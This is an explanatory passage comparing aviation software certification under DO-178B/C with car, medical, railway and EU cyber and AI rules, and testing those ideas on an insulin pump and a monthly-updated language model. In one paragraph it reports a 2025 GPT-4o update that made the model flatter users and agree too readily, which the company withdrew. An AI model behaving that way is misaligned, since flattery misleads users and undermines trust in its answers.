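| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Products with software or a network connection | Default, important (two classes), critical | The kind of product |
| EU AI Act | AI systems | Minimal, transparency duties, high-risk, prohibited | Mainly what the system is for |

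SIL stands for safety integrity level, ASIL is the automotive version, and QM means that ordinary quality management is enough.

Under ISO 26262, assessors score severity from 1 to 3, exposure from 1 to 4 and controllability from 1 (easy) to 3 (difficult). The standard gives the resulting rating in a table, but adding the scores gives the same result: 10 is ASIL D, 9 is C, 8 is B, 7 is A, and anything less is QM. Brakes that lock at motorway speed score 3 + 4 + 3 = 10. If the assessors decide that most drivers could cope, the total falls to 9 and the same brakes become ASIL C. Boeing's assessors made a similar judgement about pilots' ability to cope with MCAS.

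IEC 61508 assigns failure rates to its levels, which DO-178B explicitly does not. A SIL 4 function that operates continuously may fail dangerously at most once in 100 million hours. Engineers can calculate such a rate for hardware, but for software they choose from tables of recommended techniques. As with DO-178B, doing this work does not establish a failure rate. The 2006 edition of IEC 62304 avoided the problem by requiring manufacturers to assume that the software would fail.

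The two EU laws are still coming into force. Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required makers to report security flaws that attackers are exploiting, and its main duties start on 11 December 2027. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, set deadlines of August 2026 for high-risk systems in listed uses such as hiring, and August 2027 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment the European Commission proposed in November 2025, delays those dates to December 2027 and August 2028. Certified avionics falls outside the Cyber Resilience Act, and the AI Act largely leaves aviation to EASA's rules.

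### Plans agreed in advance

IEC 61508, ISO 26262 and IEC 62304 also require makers to write a plan, but no authority has to agree to it before the work starts. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, gives written feedback on a plan if the maker asks. Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system needs a quality management system with a written strategy for complying with the law, but nobody outside the company has to accept it in advance. An outside assessor may therefore discover a missing code review only when the product is finished, as in the gear warning project, whose reviewers first examined the work at SOI 4.

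The closest counterpart to DO-178B's Plan for Software Aspects of Certification (PSAC) is the FDA's predetermined change control plan, which Congress wrote into law in December 2022. The device manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what could go wrong. Once the FDA has authorised the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission.

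### Evidence about the released version

Mechanics often load avionics software onto an aircraft as a file. Under both editions, EASA expects the applicant to protect the file against corruption and partial loading, ensure its part number can be checked in the aircraft, and prevent loading from starting accidentally in cruise. Similarly, under UN Regulation 156, carmakers identify software that affects a vehicle's approval with a number that an inspector can check.

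The EU laws are less exact. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a maker's technical file must list at least the main software components. Under the AI Act, the file must identify the system's version and include dated and signed test reports. Neither law requires the maker to show that the released program corresponds to its source code.

In an avionics project, quality assurance staff confirm that the team can rebuild the executable object code from the archived source, a check that is useful for security as well as safety. In 2020, investigators found that intruders had tampered with the build process at SolarWinds, an American software company. Its compiled updates contained a back door that was absent from its stored source code, and up to 18,000 customers installed them. The same check on a clean machine would have produced a different program from the one SolarWinds released.

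### Trust in tools

ISO 26262 comes closest to section 12.2 of DO-178, on tool qualification. Engineers assess whether a faulty tool could introduce an error or miss one, and how likely the project team is to notice. These two assessments determine the tool confidence level, from TCL1 to TCL3. A compiler whose output is thoroughly tested can get TCL1, which needs no qualification, while a coverage tool whose results nobody checks gets TCL3.

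IEC 61508 and EN 50128 classify tools by what they do. T1 tools, such as text editors, cannot affect the program. T2 tools could fail to reveal a fault, and T3 tools, such as compilers, could introduce one. A compiler is T3 even if testers check everything it produces, which helps explain why drone makers expected to need a certified compiler.

The EU laws contain little about tools, although an AI provider must document the third-party tools it used. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a data file that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The file required a comparison with 21 values, but the installed program supplied only 20, so the program read past the end of a list. The file had passed CrowdStrike's checking tool, which also assumed 21 values, and the company released it to everyone at once. In a DO-178C project, the file would probably be a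 parameter data item with its own verification objectives. If nobody else verified the file, the checking tool would need qualification.

### Independent checks

Under IEC 61508, the assessor may be an independent person, department or organisation, depending on the possible consequences. At ASIL D, the car industry's standard calls for an assessor from outside the department that developed the item, but the assessor can work for the same company. Railway assessors have to be independent of the project. FDA staff review higher-risk medical devices in the US. In the EU, private firms called notified bodies review them, and the manufacturer pays these firms, so they have the same conflict of interest as DERs.

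The newer EU laws require outside checks less often. Under the AI Act, providers assess their own systems for most of the listed high-risk uses. Biometric identification is the main exception. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers can assess their own products in the default category, which the Commission expected to contain about 90% of products.

### Re-examination after a change

An avionics company does a change impact analysis before it decides which work to repeat, as with the gear warning's new threshold. For the aircraft itself, American rules go further and require a change and the areas it affects to meet the latest requirements unless an exception applies, according to the FAA's *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee Charter* (2026). Boeing certified the 737 MAX as a change to a design first approved in 1967. The committee is now considering whether the rule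 needs revision.

Other laws set a threshold for when a software change needs a new review. A medical device maker must make a new FDA submission if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. An AI provider needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which excludes changes it planned and documented at the first assessment. In both cases the company usually decides first whether a change meets the threshold, as an avionics company does when it classifies a change as minor.

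### What aviation has that other fields lack

An airline cannot carry passengers in an unapproved aircraft, so the applicant loses money every day that its evidence is incomplete. A regulator that sees a product only after release has to rely on fines and recalls, and by then the company has customers who want to keep the product.

The FAA could score a company on its past software problems because it had few applicants and had dealt with most of them before. The Cyber Resilience Act covers nearly every maker of connected products sold in the EU, far too many for an authority to know individually.

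An avionics assessor identifies hazards by starting from a list of functions that aircraft have had for decades and from accidents in which those functions failed. When a new function falls outside that experience, assessors can misjudge its hazards, as they did with MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX.

Aviation standards change slowly. RTCA's president told members in March 2026 that the organisation had published 18 documents in 2025, when it had expected to publish 27. Regulators then need more time to adopt the documents. RTCA published its standard on rechargeable lithium batteries in December 2017, and in June 2026 the FAA expected to issue the matching circular at the end of that year, nine years after the standard. Aviation can tolerate this delay because an aircraft design stays in production for decades, but a rule on language models that took nine years would describe products no longer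 in use.

**Accident investigation.** Independent investigators publish the causes of serious accidents, under an international convention that separates their work from assigning blame. Their reports made the mistakes in the 777's motion sensor unit and in MCAS known to every manufacturer. The EU laws require companies to report serious incidents to authorities, but they create no body that must investigate and publish the causes. Many software harms also leave no equivalent of wreckage for investigators to examine.

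The flying public pays for software safety. Suppose Level A work adds $20 million to the cost of a program. Spread over 5,000 airliners, that is $4,000 per aircraft, which no passenger will notice. The maker of a free phone app with 100,000 users would have to spend $200 per user on the same work.

These conditions also support one another. Regulators approved MCAS, and investigators later exposed its flaws. A field that adopted the paperwork without the investigators would have no comparable way to discover that its assessors had been wrong.

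### Testing the elements on two products

One product is an automatic insulin pump that takes a glucose reading every few minutes, calculates a dose and delivers it under the skin. Too much insulin can kill a sleeping person within hours. The other is a large language model that its maker offers online and updates every month.

| Element | Insulin pump | Language model updated monthly |
|---|---|---|
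| Graded rigour | Survives | Survives for a particular use, but not for the model as a whole |
| Plan agreed in advance | Survives | Survives as one plan covering many updates |
| Evidence about the exact version | Survives | Survives if it covers instructions, filters and settings as well as the model |
| Trust in tools | Survives | Survives, and matters more because models grade other models |
| Independent checks | Survive | Survive for a few major releases a year |
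| Re-examination after a change | Survives, though phones make it harder | Survives only as a complete retest |

Like avionics, the pump has one purpose and needs a regulator's approval before sale. Its designers can also reserve the most demanding assurance work for a small monitor that limits the hourly dose, as with the spoilers. Ordinary requirements-based tests would catch some of the faults that reach patients. In 2023, Insulet warned users of its Omnipod 5 phone app that the dose calculator ignored a decimal point typed first, so ".5" became 5 units.

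Phones are the weak point because neither the pump's maker nor its regulator controls them. In 2024, Tandem recalled a version of an iPhone app for its t:slim X2 pump. The app kept crashing and restarting, and the extra radio traffic drained the pump's battery, which could cause the pump to shut down. The FDA had received 224 reports of injuries by mid-April. An analysis of that update needed to cover the pump's battery as well as the app's functions.

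The pump also has an advantage over aviation, because a million people wearing the same model around the clock produce 8.8 billion hours of use a year. They would accumulate the 4.6 billion failure-free hours needed to show a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour in about six months. The calculation still requires an unchanged program and a complete record of failures. A complete record is difficult to get because low blood sugar has many causes and a patient may never suspect the software.

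A language model has no single function on which to base a software level. One person uses it to write a birthday poem and another to ask how much insulin to take. If its most dangerous use set the level, as the most critical function does for an aircraft program with several functions, every update would need Level A evidence. The AI Act deals with this by applying its high-risk duties to particular uses and giving makers of general-purpose models separate duties, which are heavier for models trained with the most computation.

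Retraining a model also defeats change impact analysis. Engineers who raise the gear warning's threshold can follow the trace links to the few items that contain the old number. A new round of training may alter every number in a model, so nobody can say which behaviour is unaffected. The company has to run all its tests again, which is easy when a computer runs and scores them, but the tests can only catch problems they cover. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily, and withdrew it within days. Automated tests and a trial with some users had given good results. A few expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for flattery.

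Outside reviewers can't keep up with monthly releases, because one on-site review on the FAA's old schedule would span about three updates. A company could instead agree on a plan with a regulator, as under the FDA's change plans, and call reviewers back when an update exceeded the plan's limits.

Online services can also release an update to a few users first, whereas no aviation authority would let an airline try out new flight controls on a small share of its passengers. If an update causes harm in one conversation in 100,000, and 1% of users hold a million conversations a day, about ten cases will occur on the first day. This approach works if somebody recognises the harm and can undo it.

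### Parts that come without records

All six elements depend on the maker knowing how its software was developed, but most software contains a lot of code that others wrote. Synopsys, which then sold tools for finding open-source code, reported in 2024 on 1,067 commercial codebases. Open source appeared in 96% of them and made up 77% of the code. An open-source project normally has source code, some tests and a list of known bugs, but no requirements. Buyers of commercial components often get even less, because the vendor doesn't share the source code.

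DO-178B and DO-178C require commercial off-the-shelf software in an aircraft to satisfy the same objectives as any other software, and the applicant has to make up for missing data. Applicants can write the missing records, argue from the software's service history, or design the system so that the component's failure matters less.

### Writing the evidence afterwards

Romanski, DeWalt and Daniels (2016), in *Reverse Engineering for Software and Digital Systems*, describe how to write missing records by reverse engineering under DO-178B. Engineers put the source code under configuration control and write low-level requirements from it. They review the code and the requirements separately, then compare the two. They repeat this one level up to produce high-level requirements, which a subject matter expert compares with what the aircraft needs.

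The expert is there because a requirement written from the code may describe the code's faults as if they were intended. Suppose the gear warning's programmer uses an open-source routine that averages the last five heights to smooth out noise. The routine adds five stored values and divides by five, but any place not yet filled holds a zero. An engineer working only from the code writes "Add the five stored values and divide by five", and the routine passes every test written from that requirement. Someone who knows what the average is for would write "Return the average of the valid heights received, up to the last five." Just after start-up, with two readings of 900 feet, the expected result is 900, but the routine returns 1,800 ÷ 5 = 360. The warning would then sound while the aircraft was still above the threshold height.

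Romanski and colleagues recommend rejecting low-level requirements that merely restate the code, since tests based on them exercise only the implementation. Too large a gap between high-level and low-level requirements is the opposite mistake, because it makes derived requirements easy to miss. They also recommend asking whether the code does more than the requirements call for, less, or something different.

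Data from 13 projects suggest that the work can find real faults. The code already ran and had been through debugging, but engineers still filed 1,464 serious problem reports against it, nearly six per thousand lines. Counting all kinds of serious problem, the rate was about eight per thousand. Nobody has established that a million-line open-source operating system would have the same rate, but if it did, it would produce about 8,000 serious reports, each needing someone who understood the code.

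Verocel reverse-engineered Level A evidence for part of the GNAT run-time library, open-source code that supports Ada programs, and the FAA approved it for use on the Boeing 787. Ada is a well-defined language and the library's functions are easy to specify, which is not true of most open-source software. *Adapting DO-178C Processes by Implementing a Reverse Engineering Technique* (2014), a study from a Turkish research institute, proposes a staged reverse-engineering method for third-party libraries and applications under DO-178C.

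Certification authorities have been uneasy about reverse engineering. Their team, CAST, published a paper of concerns about it in 2003. DO-178B is inconsistent on the subject, since one passage permits reverse engineering to replace missing data and another requires developers to derive the low-level requirements from the high-level ones. In the survey by Romanski and colleagues, 18% of certification staff and DERs said they rejected any project that used reverse engineering. Developers reported that fewer than 5% of such projects were initially rejected and that only one never gained approval.

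An applicant must reassess the evidence for each new version of the component. Open-source projects may release security fixes every few weeks, so the applicant has to choose between repeating the analysis and flying a version with known flaws.

### Arguing from years of use

Service history seems a natural source of evidence for software that millions of people already run. To qualify on service history at ASIL D under ISO 26262, a component needs about 1.2 billion hours of service without an observed incident, which corresponds to 70% confidence that the incident rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour (ln(1/0.3) ÷ 10⁻⁹ ≈ 1.2 × 10⁹). A million cars, each driven 400 hours a year, would accumulate those hours in three years.

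Open-source software has probably run for enough hours to be judged on its service history, but users don't report how long they ran a particular version, in what conditions, or every time it failed. Its use on web servers is also weak evidence of how it would behave on an aircraft computer.

Specialists disagree about whether service history is a statistical argument. *Topics on Software Advancements (TOSA) Plenary Meeting 4* (Hoag and Ferrand, 2020) records an exchange between members of the joint RTCA and EUROCAE committee. George Romanski, by then at the FAA, wrote that service history did not use statistics because software faults have no known distribution. Tammy Reeve of Patmos Engineering replied that in her experience the FAA had only ever approved it with real numbers. Both were giving personal views. The committee did not resolve the question in its new guidance. According to RTCA,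 it will instead write a separate report on where its members agreed and disagreed, and what information would settle the matter.

### DO-395 and Levels A and B

DO-395, the supplement on commercial and open-source software, began in 2019, when RTCA and EUROCAE asked whether their software standards suited drones and a group of specialists identified off-the-shelf software as one of the gaps. The committee decided in November 2020 to write a supplement.

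The release for Levels C and D is late. RTCA had planned to finish reviewing it by June 2024. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-337* (2025) invited comments on the European version until 27 March 2025. EUROCAE's *WG-117 SG-2* lists that version as a draft with a target of 30 June 2026. It also lists June 2027 for both the release that adds Levels A and B and the report on service history.

The regulators have promised nothing on the higher levels. In December 2025, a member from Garmin asked whether commercial software could achieve a high level of criticality. According to RTCA, the FAA and EASA representatives each answered that they needed more information and that their experts were studying the question. The Ada library on the 787 shows that outside code can reach Level A when somebody produces the full evidence. The open question is presumably whether less evidence would be enough,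 and the lack of consensus on service history rules out the most obvious alternative. Hardware guidance is further along, since EASA's *AMC 20-152A Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware (AEH)* already covers commercial chips and circuit designs.

Other fields require less evidence for off-the-shelf components. Under the medical device standard IEC 62304, such a component is "software of unknown provenance". The device maker states what it needs from the component and, in the higher safety classes, checks the published list of known bugs for any that could cause harm. The maker does not have to show what else the component does. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers to exercise due diligence over components, including open-source ones, and to report flaws they find to whoever maintains them. Volunteers who publish code non-commercially have no such duties, so responsibility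 lies with the company that sells the product.

Neither approach would reliably find an unwanted feature before an attacker did. Log4j, a widely used open-source component for recording events, could load and run code from another computer when it recorded a specially written message. Most programs that contained Log4j had no use for this feature, which attackers began exploiting widely in December 2021. Tracing all code to a requirement, as developers must under DO-178, could have exposed the feature, but few makers could have afforded that work for a logging component.

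IEC 61508 offers a middle course by letting an assessor judge existing software on evidence that its maker assembles after the software is written. BriefGlance's *Codethink Unlocks Open Source for Safety-Critical Systems* (2026) reports an announcement by the software company Codethink that its operating system CTRL OS, which uses open source, had achieved SIL 3. If the assessment holds up, it suggests that the method can work on large components, although SIL 3 and Level A require different evidence.

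### Aviation as a model for AI rules

Several recent proposals for AI borrow from aviation or resemble it, but each takes only part of the model. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) adapts methods from nuclear power and aerospace for estimating the likelihood of rare disasters. The aerospace methods work best on parts with measured failure rates. Aviation authorities use them for whole systems but decline to assign software a failure probability, and a trained model offers even less basis for one.

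Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Unlike DO-178B's software levels, these describe how much confidence an outside auditor can offer in a company's claims. The proposal adapts DO-178B's use of independent checks, whereas the EU laws mostly leave checking to the company.

A US Senate bill from September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, comes closer to requiring approval before use. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed that developers of the most advanced systems take part in a government testing programme, and that nobody deploy such a system without complying. The bill sets no objectives for developers to meet, so a testing agency would have to decide each case on its own judgement.

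Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate hearing in May 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI, although he had suggested a licensing agency to the Senate two years earlier. His company would be hurt by delays, but his point about speed is fair, since aviation's procedures depend on designs that last for decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also opposed licensing, arguing that it would concentrate AI in a few companies and make society more fragile. They preferred measures that limit the damage when something goes wrong. Aviation has ended up with very few makers of large airliners, although certification is only one of the reasons.

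A more technical objection is that the evidence concerns the process instead of the product. The National Research Council's committee raised it, as did Wassyng, Maibaum and Lawford in *On Software Certification*, which compares software with a baby walker that has to pass precisely defined tests with measurable results. The objection is stronger for AI than for avionics, because a record of how a company trained a model explains little about what the model will do, and no reviewer can make up for that by reading the code.

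An AI rule would also have to start earlier than aircraft approval does. A company can run an unreleased model on its own computers for months, and if the model has internet access, it can do harm there. Aviation authorities deal with the similar problem of test flights by issuing permits that restrict who may be aboard and where the aircraft may fly.
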